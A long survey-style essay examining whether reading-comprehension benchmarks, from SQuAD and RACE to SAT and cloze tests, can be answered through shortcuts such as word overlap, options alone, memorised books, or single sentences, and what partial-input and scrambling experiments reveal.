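Kaushik and Lipton tested how much of the passage mattered by cutting each story in the Children's Book Test down to its last sentence, the one just before the question. They used a version of the key-value memory network that stores whole sentences.

| Missing word | All 20 sentences | Last sentence only |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Common noun | 31.6% | 24.8% |
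| Verb | 48.8% | 45.0% |
| Preposition | 34.1% | 37.9% |

The paper's abstract concludes that, of a story's twenty sentences, "only the last is needed for comparably accurate prediction". The evidence for this is weak. With the whole story, the network got only 22.6% of the names right, while the Gated Attention Reader got 74.9%. The network was making very little use of the story, so removing nineteen sentences could do little harm. Another version of the network, which stores short windows of words, scored 29.1% on names with no story. Accuracy on common nouns did fall, by almost seven points, when only the last sentence was kept.

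The paper's discussion is more careful than its abstract and limits the claim to "some models". Making the same cut with the Gated Attention Reader would settle the matter, but the paper doesn't include that experiment. Its general advice holds up better. It recommends that anyone who publishes a benchmark report scores without the question, without the passage, and with less of the passage. It also raises the concern that researchers have little reason to do this, because an unflattering baseline could make a paper harder to publish.

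A similar problem affects their results on bAbI, a set of 20 tasks made of short artificial stories. Passage-only systems got more than half the answers right on 14 of the tasks. On the third task, the system scored 60% with random questions and 39% with the real ones. Real questions can hardly contain less information than random ones, so the full system must have learned the task badly.

### People without the passage

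Education researchers had run the same experiment on people decades earlier. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave undergraduates reading questions from the SAT, the American college-entrance exam, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those who did well tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and the questions that were hard with the passages tended to be hard without them. Katz and colleagues concluded that the task largely measures things other than reading comprehension.

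Freedle and Kostin (1994), in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, disputed this, and Katz and a co-author defended it in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, pointing again to the high correlation between scores with and without the passages. The correlation is weaker support than it seems, because people who read well tend to have large vocabularies and a lot of general knowledge, which help with or without a text. The two scores would therefore correlate even if reading the passage raised everyone's score.

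Reading the passage does raise scores. Shortly before the SAT changed, Powers and Wilson studied its new questions in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (1993). According to Education Week (1994), they gave the questions without passages to 350 high-school juniors and compared the results with those of 10,000 students who had taken the full test. The juniors beat chance but did worse than the students who had the passages, by as much as 21 percentage points on some items. A later study of the revised exam, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, still classed more than 60% of the items as flawed.

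In 2006, Keenan and Betjemann reported the same weakness in the Gray Oral Reading Test, finding that people who had not read its stories could answer most of the questions at better than chance. The fifth edition has completely revised questions. PAR, which sells the test, states that the open-ended format ensures the questions depend on the passage. Open-ended questions remove the clues in answer options, but a reader can still answer some of them from general knowledge.

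Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, connected the human and machine results item by item. They trained a system on the questions and options of RACE++, an enlarged version of the RACE exam benchmark, without the passages. It scored 57.3%, against 85.0% for a system with the passages and 25% for guessing. To see which questions were to blame, they converted the system's uncertainty about each one into an *effective number of options*. If the system assigns probability P(*y*) to option *y*, then

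*N* = 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σ P(*y*) log₂ P(*y*).

One question asks for the name of Mina's sister, with the options Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Suppose that, without the passage, the system rules out David and finds the other three equally likely. Then *H* is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and *N* is 3, so including David adds no difficulty. The passage mentions "her sister Emma", which lowers *N* to 1 and *H* to 0, so the passage supplies 1.58 bits. Liusie and colleagues use this drop in *H* to measure how much an item depends on its passage.

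Three graduate students then answered 200 of the questions without the passages. They got 92% right on the 100 questions where the system's confidence had been highest, and 32% on the 100 where it had been lowest. So the system's confident answers were mostly to questions that educated people can also answer without reading, and much of what it used was general knowledge. A passage-free system trained on RACE++ also scored 54% on CosmosQA, a different benchmark about everyday situations, and learning the quirks of one set of exam writers could hardly explain that score.

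Here too, it can be hard to tell whether the passage adds little or the system reads it poorly. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) reports scores for English exams at four levels. Systems that weren't given the passage scored around 50% at every level. With the passage, the score was 90% at the easiest level but 57% at the second hardest, where the score without it was 51%. The paper cites this as evidence that the harder exams require more difficult comprehension. But a score of 57% on that exam is almost no evidence that the system can read the texts.

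### Choosing an option without the question

Researchers can test a large language model without retraining it by leaving part of the item out of the prompt. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the options from three multiple-choice benchmarks, with a few solved examples to show the format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat the score for always choosing the most common answer letter. The best result was 58.5% on HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a short description continues. People wrote HellaSwag's correct continuations and a machine wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal the answer.

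Balepur and colleagues then tried to work out how the models answered without the question. When they made all four options identical or blank, accuracy fell to about the baseline, which rules out memorised answer letters but not other kinds of memorisation. The models usually scored lower when they judged each option on its own than when they saw all four together, so they were probably comparing the options. Finally, the researchers asked a model to guess the missing question and answer that. In a sample of 43 correct answers to guessed questions that made sense, 42% of the guesses had the same meaning as the original question.

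Newer models do this more often. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the items in ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, correctly from the options alone. When a model's written reasoning on ARC included a guess at the question, the guess matched the original 83% of the time if the model answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. Written reasoning is only partial evidence of what a model did, as the paper acknowledges.

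Other correct answers came from cruder shortcuts. One question asks which item could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong.

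Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, turn this distinction into a rule for auditing benchmarks. They flag an item only if models can choose the right option without seeing the question and the question they infer differs from the real one. They reason that a model that reconstructs a science question and then answers it has used the science knowledge the item was meant to test. This defence doesn't carry over to reading comprehension, because a model that infers a passage's content from four options hasn't read the passage, and reading is the skill under test.

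Training a model to answer without the question still exposes more shortcuts than prompting it to do so. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the options alone. It reached 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam benchmark where guessing earns 10%, compared with 23% when they prompted the same model without training it. The trained model also got 93% on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, which was higher than its 87% on the original. The cleaning had reduced the accuracy of models prompted without the question, but, as with *Who did What*, it left other shortcuts in place.

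Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the options, letting the model write its own answer, and having a second model compare that answer with the correct one. This removes every clue in the options, but the model can still give an answer it has memorized.

### Remembering the book

The name cloze, in which a system fills in the one name missing from a short extract of a novel, shows how large this problem can be. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues drew 100 extracts from each of 571 works of fiction. In one, from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator is about to interview a stranger and is "inwardly cursing" someone for not giving her a short biography of him. Nothing in the extract suggests who that is, but GPT-4 correctly answered "Kate". One of the researchers tried the task using only the extracts and got none right, while always answering "Mary" would score 0.6%.

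On a cloze test by Chang and colleagues, GPT-4 got 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% on the first Harry Potter novel, but only 2% on a group of English-language novels from outside the United States and Britain. Its accuracy on older books rose with the number of copies of their text on the web. A high score on this test is evidence of memory rather than reading, which in effect reverses the usual purpose of a cloze test.

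Larger models memorize more. *OWL* reports that the smallest model in the Llama 3.1 family correctly filled in 8.5% of the names in English novels, the largest 33.1%, and GPT-4o 38.6%. Accuracy was close to zero on books published in 2024, which were probably too recent to be in the training data. Shuffling the words of the English extracts lowered accuracy by at most about 12 points, so the models could still recall some names when the sentences no longer made sense. The method is less sensitive outside famous fiction. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) applied a variant to research papers and found that newer models scored up to about 10 points higher on papers from their training data than on other papers, while older models scored only slightly higher.

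When Kaushik and Lipton's systems answered correctly without the passage, the items had to be flawed, or at least answerable from a pattern that many items shared. A current model may instead have the book in its training data, so a correct answer without the passage doesn't necessarily mean the item is flawed. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy, measured with the text supplied, can't separate answers found in the text from answers the model would have given without it.

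Several benchmark makers now measure how well models answer without the passage. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, 12 models averaged 73% with the document and 31% without it. Removing the document lowered accuracy only modestly on questions that common sense could answer, but much more on questions about details. In *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026), a model answered 44.1% of the questions about a literary work from memory.

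Others use the passage-free score to remove questions. *RECON* (2026) gave three models 1,604 questions without the relevant case files and discarded any that at least two models got right. It warns that the same models' passage-free scores on the remaining questions will be too low, since these are mostly questions they had just failed. A safer precaution is to use texts too new for anyone to know. *OKBench* (2025) generates questions from fresh news, and people who tried them before reading the articles got 10% right.

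### A low score does not clear a benchmark

A high score on a partial-input baseline can reveal a flaw in a benchmark, but a score near chance doesn't prove that the benchmark is good. Feng and colleagues show this using natural language inference, a task with a similar structure to reading comprehension. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the system must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

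They added a meaningless code word to each sentence, A, C or E to the premise and B, D or F to the hypothesis, and chose the pair according to the correct answer:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

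Every row and every column of the table contains each answer once, so a system given only the premise or only the hypothesis gets no information about the answer from that sentence's code word. A system given both can look up every correct answer in the table without understanding either sentence.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case of this in SNLI, a widely used collection of such sentence pairs. A system given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, so the system solved 15% of the items that had looked free of shortcuts when it saw only the hypothesis. In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". Children near cameras are usually smiling in the training items, so the system chose contradiction.

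The CNN benchmark is a much larger example of the same thing. A system given only the question or only the article can't use the overlap between them, so the benchmark passes Kaushik and Lipton's test even though local cues are enough to answer almost all of its questions.

### Able to ignore the passage, but not ignoring it

A high partial-input score can also mislead, because systems given the full item may still use the rest of it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by rewriting premises. One SNLI hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field, so the answer is contradiction. In the rewritten premise, the ox carries her across the Sahara, so the answer is entailment. A system that relied on the hypothesis alone would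 give the same answer both times.

They made 600 such edits, half to SNLI items and half to items from a related task, choosing items that a simpler or partial-input system had already got right. A standard language model of the time, trained on the full items, mostly changed its answers correctly. It scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of SNLI edit, but only 42% on the sixth, which turned neutral items into entailments. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the result. Srikanth and Rudinger's own description of such baselines as "agnostic warning signs" is better.

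This result is more reassuring about the model than about the benchmark. Srikanth and Rudinger show that a particular model uses its context, but they needed 600 new items because they could not tell this from the original score. Similarly, a RACE++ score of 57% alone doesn't show whether a system read the passages, since a system without them gets the same score. A score of 85% is better evidence of reading, because no system in Liusie and colleagues' study came near it without the passages.

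The evidence on answer options also favours the models. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, assembled 820 commonsense questions to test whether models rely on the options alone. None of the 12 language models they tested showed signs of this when also given the question.

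## Finding the one matching sentence in short-passage question answering

Models did poorly on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, when Kaushik and Lipton removed the question or the paragraph. But a system given both can still take a shortcut by finding the sentence that most resembles the question, copying an answer from it and ignoring the rest of the paragraph.

### Questions written with the answer in view

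Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, showed crowd workers paragraphs, about five sentences long on average, from 536 Wikipedia articles. Workers had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions, and they highlighted the shortest run of words that answered each one. This produced 107,785 questions.

People who write a question while looking at its answer tend to reuse the words in front of them. Rajpurkar and colleagues expected this when they built SQuAD, so they reminded workers to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting. But a name or a technical term usually has no synonym, and the workers had less than a minute per question. One of them asked "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" about a paragraph that says "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak." *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*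 (2025) reports that, on average, 53% of the words in a SQuAD question also occur in its paragraph, compared with 46% for OneStopQA, a benchmark with passages of similar length.

Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 questions by hand and found that every one differed in wording or grammar from the sentence that answered it. A third involved a synonym, and 64% had a different sentence structure. Only 13.6% required combining sentences, including questions where the reader just had to work out what a pronoun referred to.

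### The type-and-overlap rule

Two papers describe how a system could exploit the shared wording: Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, and Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* Their ideas combine into a short algorithm:

1. Infer the type of answer from the question word: a date for "when", a person for "who", a number for "how many".
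2. For each sentence in the passage, count how many times the question's words occur in it. Skip words such as "the" and "did", and treat "e-mail" and "e-mails" as the same word.
3. Choose the sentence with the highest count.
4. Return the expression of the right type in that sentence. If there are several, return the one closest to the matching words.

Sugawara and colleagues give an example from an article on the film *Spectre*. The question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The first sentence of the passage states that hackers targeted Sony Pictures Entertainment in November 2014 and released details of confidential e-mails between Sony executives. The second mentions memos about the production, and the third mentions a statement by the production company.

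| Word in the question | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hackers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| get | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sony | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pictures | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e-mail | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A "when" question needs a date, and the only date in sentence 1 is November 2014, which is correct. The rule finds it without connecting "get into" with "targeted". It would also give the same answer, with the same count of five, to the invented question "When did Sony executives e-mail the hackers?", which the passage does not answer.

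In this case a system does not even need to count words, because the passage contains only one date. BiDAF, a neural network among the best on SQuAD in 2016, answered correctly when Sugawara and colleagues gave it only the passage and the word "When".

Finding the right sentence is not generally enough to answer the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested a baseline that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question, then chooses a phrase from it, also by word matching, without considering the type of answer. It scored 20% F1, against 86.8% for people. A Wikipedia sentence contains many phrases, so the baseline depends heavily on how it picks the sentence.

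### A network built to follow the rule

Weissenborn and colleagues built a small neural network around both steps. It considers every run of up to ten words in the passage as a possible answer *a* and scores it as

*g*(*a*) = *g*_type(*a*) + *g*_context(*a*).

The type score measures how well the run fits the question word or a phrase such as "what year". The context score depends on how many of the question's words occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side of the run. The network makes almost no use of word order. It scored 56.2% F1 on SQuAD and 37.6% on NewsQA, whose articles are several times longer. The best systems of the time scored about 20 points more on each.

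The second network, FastQA, reads the passage in order, so it can use some grammar. In its simplest form it scored 58.2%. Marking each passage word for whether it also occurs in the question raised the score to 71.8%. Some of that gain probably comes from giving the network information about the question while it reads the passage, which the unmarked version lacked. With a few more additions, FastQA scored 77.1% on the SQuAD test set, less than a point behind the best single system then on the leaderboard.

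Weissenborn and colleagues then looked at individual answers. The rule could account for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 wrong ones, and they conclude that FastQA, and probably its competitors, mostly learned the rule. The errors are stronger evidence for this than the correct answers, which a system that understood the passage would also have given. For example, one question asks which religion the Yuan dynasty discouraged in order to support Buddhism. The passage says that Buddhism flourished, especially Tibetan Buddhism, while Taoism endured persecution. FastQA answered "Tibetan", which is the right kind of word and appears next to a word from the question.

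### Twelve benchmarks, sorted by word overlap

Sugawara and colleagues used the rule to sort the questions in 12 benchmarks by whether the correct answer lay in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. They then compared a neural network's scores on the two groups. They used BiDAF for benchmarks where the system copies or composes an answer, and the Gated Attention Reader for multiple choice. The table gives scores for six of the benchmarks, with F1 for the first four and accuracy for MCTest and RACE.

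| Benchmark | Sentences per passage | Answers in the most similar sentence | Score on these | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 5.2 | 76.3% | 80.6 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 30.3 | 46.3% | 59.7 | 53.5 |
| TriviaQA | 28.5 | 20.5% | 65.1 | 45.2 |
| QAngaroo | 57.2 | 4.2% | 49.2 | 49.3 |
| MCTest | 18.4 | 33.5% | 33.1 | 34.9 |
| RACE | 17.9 | 23.2% | 40.8 | 43.3 |

NewsQA's share is lower than SQuAD's, but its passages have six times as many sentences, so a sentence picked at random would contain the answer about one time in thirty, compared with one in five on SQuAD. Relative to random choice, word overlap is a better guide on NewsQA, even though its question writers saw a headline and not the article. The writers of TriviaQA's quiz questions saw neither, and its share is less than half of NewsQA's on passages of about the same length. This fits the idea that question writers borrow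 words from whatever text they can see.

BiDAF scored 14 points higher on SQuAD when the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question. But it still scored 66.4% when the answer was in another sentence, so it can't have been just counting words shared with the question.

To test the other half of the rule, Sugawara and colleagues gave the systems only the first few words of each question.

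| Benchmark | Whole question | First four words | First two | First word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| NewsQA | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| QAngaroo | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| MCTest | 34.3 | 36.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| RACE | 42.7 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 36.4 |

The question word alone is seldom enough to answer a SQuAD question, so items like the Sony one, with a single candidate of the right type, are not typical. QAngaroo differs because its questions are database entries with a blank, and the first "word" of each is the whole name of a relation, such as country of citizenship.

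The multiple-choice benchmarks MCTest and RACE don't fit the pattern. The system did slightly worse on them when the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question, and shortening the question to one word barely lowered its score, if at all. Sugawara and colleagues infer that the MCTest questions were so difficult that reading them in full didn't help. A simpler explanation, as with Kaushik and Lipton's bAbI results, is that the system had learned the task badly. MCTest has only 2,640 questions, and the system scored less than ten points above the 25% expected from guessing.

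### Easy and hard subsets

Sugawara and colleagues split each benchmark into easy and hard questions. A question counted as hard if its answer was not in the sentence most similar to the question and the system got no credit when given only the question's first two words. By this definition, 15.7% of the questions in SQuAD, 30.0% in NewsQA and 58.8% in RACE were hard. BiDAF's F1 on SQuAD was 77.2% overall but 45.2% on the hard questions. On NewsQA, it was 56.4% overall and 40.9% on the hard questions.

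They take these drops as a sign that people had overestimated the systems. But part of each drop comes from how they chose the questions. Removing the questions a system answers correctly from two words also removes its lucky guesses, and a system that barely uses the question will repeat its wrong answers when given the rest. Accuracy on the hard part of MCTest was 4.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, and difficulty alone can't push a guesser below chance.

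The hand annotation doesn't have this problem. Sugawara and colleagues labelled 30 questions from each subset of each benchmark, 720 in all, without knowing which subset a question came from. In SQuAD they judged 45 of the 60 to be valid questions with more than one plausible candidate answer. Word matching was enough for 13 of the 22 easy questions and 5 of the 23 hard ones. Background knowledge was necessary for 5 of the easy questions and 11 of the hard ones. So the split at least roughly separated questions by the skill they need.

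Hard SQuAD questions did not need more than one sentence more often than easy ones did. Five of the easy questions and four of the hard ones needed more than one, and these counts are generous because the annotators treated a subordinate clause as a sentence. In most of the other benchmarks, hard questions were more likely than easy ones to need more than one sentence. SQuAD questions were usually hard because they required an inference within one sentence, such as recognising a fact under a different description.

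In RACE, by the same count, 40 of the 59 valid questions needed more than one sentence, and word matching was enough for only 7. About a third asked about the author's purpose or the passage as a whole. An exam writer can ask for a suitable title because the options need not appear in the text, whereas a SQuAD worker had to highlight the answer in the paragraph, which rules out most such questions.

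### How often one sentence is enough

A question may need only one sentence even if that sentence is not the one most similar to the question, so Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, counted how many sentences a person needs to answer each of 50 randomly chosen SQuAD questions. One sentence was enough for 45, three needed two sentences, one needed three or more, and one could not be answered without outside knowledge. One sentence was therefore enough for 92% of the answerable questions (95% interval about 81% to 97%). Language models could extend such a count with little labor, but *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) reports that they mark fewer sentences as necessary than human experts do, and often just one.

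Min and colleagues also trained one of the best systems of the time on only the sentence that contained the answer. It scored 85.1% F1 with that sentence and 83.1% with the whole paragraph. This comparison slightly favors the single sentence, because providing the right sentence is already a large hint. So they trained a selector to find the relevant sentences. With its selections, a simpler system scored 79.8%, against 79.9% with the whole paragraph.

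TF-IDF, a crude, old search-engine method that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight, ranked the right sentence first for 81.2% of SQuAD questions and 49.8% of NewsQA questions. Both figures are close to what Sugawara and colleagues found by simply counting shared words. A high SQuAD score is therefore good evidence that a system can find a short answer in a sentence, but almost no evidence that it can connect one sentence with another.

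### Adding a sentence that matches

If a system relies on resemblance to the question, a second sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it should mislead the system. Jia and Liang (2017) tested this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* by adding one such sentence to the end of each paragraph.

One of their examples starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program first changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones, so ABC becomes NBC and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then takes a fake answer, in this case "Central Park", from a fixed list with one entry for each type of answer. Using about 50 grammar rules, it combines the changed question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park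 handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowd workers correct the grammar, and three others reject any sentence that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer. The answer to the original question does not change.

In the main test, AddSent, the program tries up to five approved versions on a system and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. AddOneSent adds one version at random. Jia and Liang ran both tests on 16 published systems and on people, using 1,000 SQuAD questions.

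| | Original F1 | AddOneSent | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 systems | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

AddOneSent compares people and systems more fairly than AddSent, which takes the worst of five attempts. Taking the worst attempt lowers human scores too, because people make occasional mistakes, and most of the new human errors under AddSent were unrelated to the added sentence. For the four systems that Jia and Liang studied in detail, 96.6% of the new errors were answers copied from the added sentence.

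BiDAF also made fewer errors when the question shared wording with the paragraph. Of the questions it still answered correctly after the distractor was added, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong because of the distractor. A question that closely repeats the paragraph still matches the true sentence better than it matches the distractor.

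However, the systems did more than count identical words. Another question asks for "the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII". The paragraph says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the distractor says that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. Elway's sentence shares four content words with the question and Dean's shares two, so the type-and-overlap rule would correctly choose Elway, but BiDAF chose Dean. Jia and Liang's program had picked replacement names and numbers whose vectors were close to those of the originals. Comparing vectors helps a network recognise synonyms, but the network can also easily treat XXXIII and XXXIV as nearly the same word, which makes it vulnerable to these distractors.

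Ordinary text seldom contains distractors like these. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) replaced SQuAD paragraphs with versions that Wikipedia editors had changed, and the tested systems' scores fell by at most about 3%. Distractor tests show how a system found its answers, but they exaggerate how often it would answer wrongly on an average article.

### What retraining repaired

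Training BiDAF on distractors helped little once the distractors changed. Jia and Liang added one to each training paragraph, without the human corrections, and retrained the model. Its AddSent score rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, close to its 75.1% on normal paragraphs. But when they moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used a new list of fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2%, compared with 34.3% for a model trained without distractors. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid the old fake answers, such as Jeff Dean.

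*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) responds to this by putting training distractors in random positions and varying the fake answers. More varied examples alone did not deal with the antonyms, so its system also gets explicit data on which words are opposites or synonyms.

In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) almost closed the gap between AddSent and ordinary questions using ELECTRA, a language model that is small by current standards. Their best version gave exactly the right answer to 89.9% of AddSent questions and 90.7% of ordinary ones. BiDAF had also nearly recovered, but its score fell when the distractors were placed elsewhere, so a high score on AddSent after training on AddSent doesn't by itself show that a system has stopped matching words.

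### Current language models

Larger models and models trained for longer depend less on matching words. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) measures this dependence as a model's accuracy on items where shared words point to the right answer minus its accuracy on items where they point to the wrong one.

SQuAD 2.0 gives a clearer indication because it adds more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not, like the invented one about Sony executives e-mailing the hackers, and a system must decline to answer them. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) tested models on 10,000 questions, of which 5,010 were unanswerable. Without any training on the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.7%, about the same as the 86.8% recorded for people. Llama 3.3 70B scored 94.2% after training on SQuAD. A system that always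 copied something from the best-matching sentence could score at most 49.9%, so these models can't be following that simple rule.

The two untrained models' remaining errors may not be real errors. When they answered questions labeled unanswerable, another language model acting as judge accepted over 90% of their answers. Either many of the benchmark's labels are wrong or the judge accepts too many wrong answers.

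Misleading text still lowers accuracy somewhat. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) placed a strongly distracting passage beside the one with the answer, and language models' accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) tested five fairly small open models on puzzles surrounded by similar puzzles. The similar puzzles lowered accuracy in arithmetic and analogies, where they suggested a competing method. Accuracy did not fall when the task was to follow a chain of statements about named things, but the models resisted distraction there by matching the names in the question to the right chain.

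Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, report much larger losses, of up to 80%. That figure is a small model's drop in the harmonic mean of 11 tests, which a single score near zero can drag down. The model's ordinary average fell by about 45%. Strong models also had some severe losses. On MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions draw on several passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.3% to 37.4% when Lee and colleagues added text that a language model had written to resemble the question. Adding a random document lowered the score only to 85.0%.

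The resemblance clearly mattered, but these distractors may not be comparable with Jia and Liang's. Lee and colleagues describe filtering meant to remove text that helped with the question, while Jia and Liang had people reject any sentence that contradicted the right answer. Without such a check, a distractor can state a wrong answer outright. A model that repeats it has relied on a false document, which is a different mistake from confusing Jeff Dean with John Elway.

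## What happens to scores when the text is scrambled

Researchers can also shuffle a passage's sentences without adding or removing any words. If an item depends on how the sentences connect, scores should fall. If they don't fall, the people or systems tested were probably answering from one sentence at a time. Education researchers tried this on people in the 1970s, decades before computer scientists tried it on machines.

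Shuffling sentences changes only their order. In Nancy's story, the words "found nobody there", which rule out "ask", are still on the page after shuffling. So scrambling tests whether an item depends on sentence order. To test whether it depends on other sentences at all, an experimenter has to remove them, by printing each sentence alone or moving it into an unrelated text.

### Scrambled cloze tests for people

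McKamey (2006), in *Getting Closure on Cloze*, traces the scrambling method to Oller, who cut up and scrambled cloze passages in 1975. Two years later, Chihara, Oller and colleagues prepared two passages, one missing every sixth word and the other every seventh, and gave them in normal or scrambled order to 41 native speakers and 201 Japanese learners of English. Both groups did worse on the scrambled versions, and the researchers concluded that cloze items are sensitive to constraints that span sentences.

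In 1980, however, Kibby found that scrambling the text made no significant difference to scores, though isolating the sentences lowered them modestly. In 1982 Shanahan, Kamil and Tobin also found no significant effect of sentence order. They concluded that readers can usually fill a blank using only the sentence that contains it, so the cloze test misses an essential part of reading.

Their critics mostly attacked the method. Shanahan's group had lengthened or shortened sentences until each contained a multiple of five words. Henk replied that this had probably disturbed the connections in the text, which would have left fewer for scrambling to break. Markham (1988), in *The Cloze Procedure and Intersentential Comprehension in College-Level German*, describes this objection and also criticizes studies on the other side. Chihara's group had printed the scrambled version as a numbered list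 of sentences, so it looked like a different task. Cziko, who found an effect of order in 1978, had cut texts into pieces of 10 to 50 words, ignoring sentence boundaries, so his readers may have lost points because the sentences themselves were broken.

Markham tried to avoid all of this by keeping each sentence whole, separating neighbouring sentences, and letting the distance between blanks vary slightly. The 124 students of German had 30 minutes, a limit meant to keep them from working out the original order. When only the exact missing word counted, students with the normal text got 34.0% right and students with the scrambled text got 31.0%. With synonyms accepted, the scores were 62.5% and 59.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Markham also swapped five sentences between the two unrelated passages. Students filled the blanks in those sentences about as well in the unrelated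 passage (46.1%) as in the original (46.9%). He concluded that cloze is mainly a sentence-level task.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. A 95% confidence interval for the change in exact-word scores, calculated from Markham's analysis of variance, runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of about seven. If a third of the blanks depended on another sentence and scrambling made those blanks 20 points harder, the overall score would fall by less than seven points, which Markham could easily have missed.

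Other results are just as mixed. Mayer's *The Effect of Intersentential Constraints on Cloze Test Performance* tested children in two grades and adults on 12 versions of a cloze test. Order significantly affected scores on two versions, and readers' prior knowledge of the topic affected scores on five. In 1985, Staphorsius and Krom repeated the Shanahan experiment in the Netherlands with groups matched for reading ability and did find a significant effect of order.

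### Why the experiments disagree

One reason is that deleting every fifth or seventh word removes many function words, such as "of" and "the", because they are common in English. As Alderson and Bachman argued, a reader can usually restore these from the grammar of the sentence. Some content words are just as easy to restore, such as "sisters" in "brothers and sisters".

In two small studies that McKamey describes, language learners thought aloud as they filled in blanks. Sasaki gave eight learners a text with every sixth word missing, and they mostly used information from the same clause as the blank. Yamashita gave 12 learners a text with blanks chosen to require information from other sentences, and they most often used information from elsewhere in the text.

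Mechanical deletion still produces some blanks that depend on other sentences. In *Another Turn in the Conversation*, Jonz (1990) classified the blanks in eight published cloze tests and found that the procedure was highly sensitive to ties between sentences. In a later analysis, he put the average share of blanks that depend on other sentences at 32% (cited in Kleijn, 2018). Classifying blanks depends partly on judgment, though. When Jonz reclassified blanks that Bachman had sorted, his results differed significantly from Bachman's.

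*Clozing the gap* (2020) used an experiment instead of the expert's judgment to find the least context that people needed to fill each of 449 blanks with the right word. Native speakers saw varying amounts of the text around the blanks. Trace (2023), in *The Influence of Passage Cohesion on Cloze Test Item Difficulty*, reports that 100 blanks needed only the sentence and 72 needed more. So 42% of the 172 blanks that could be sorted needed context beyond the sentence. The other 277 either depended on knowledge from outside the text or had several acceptable answers, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

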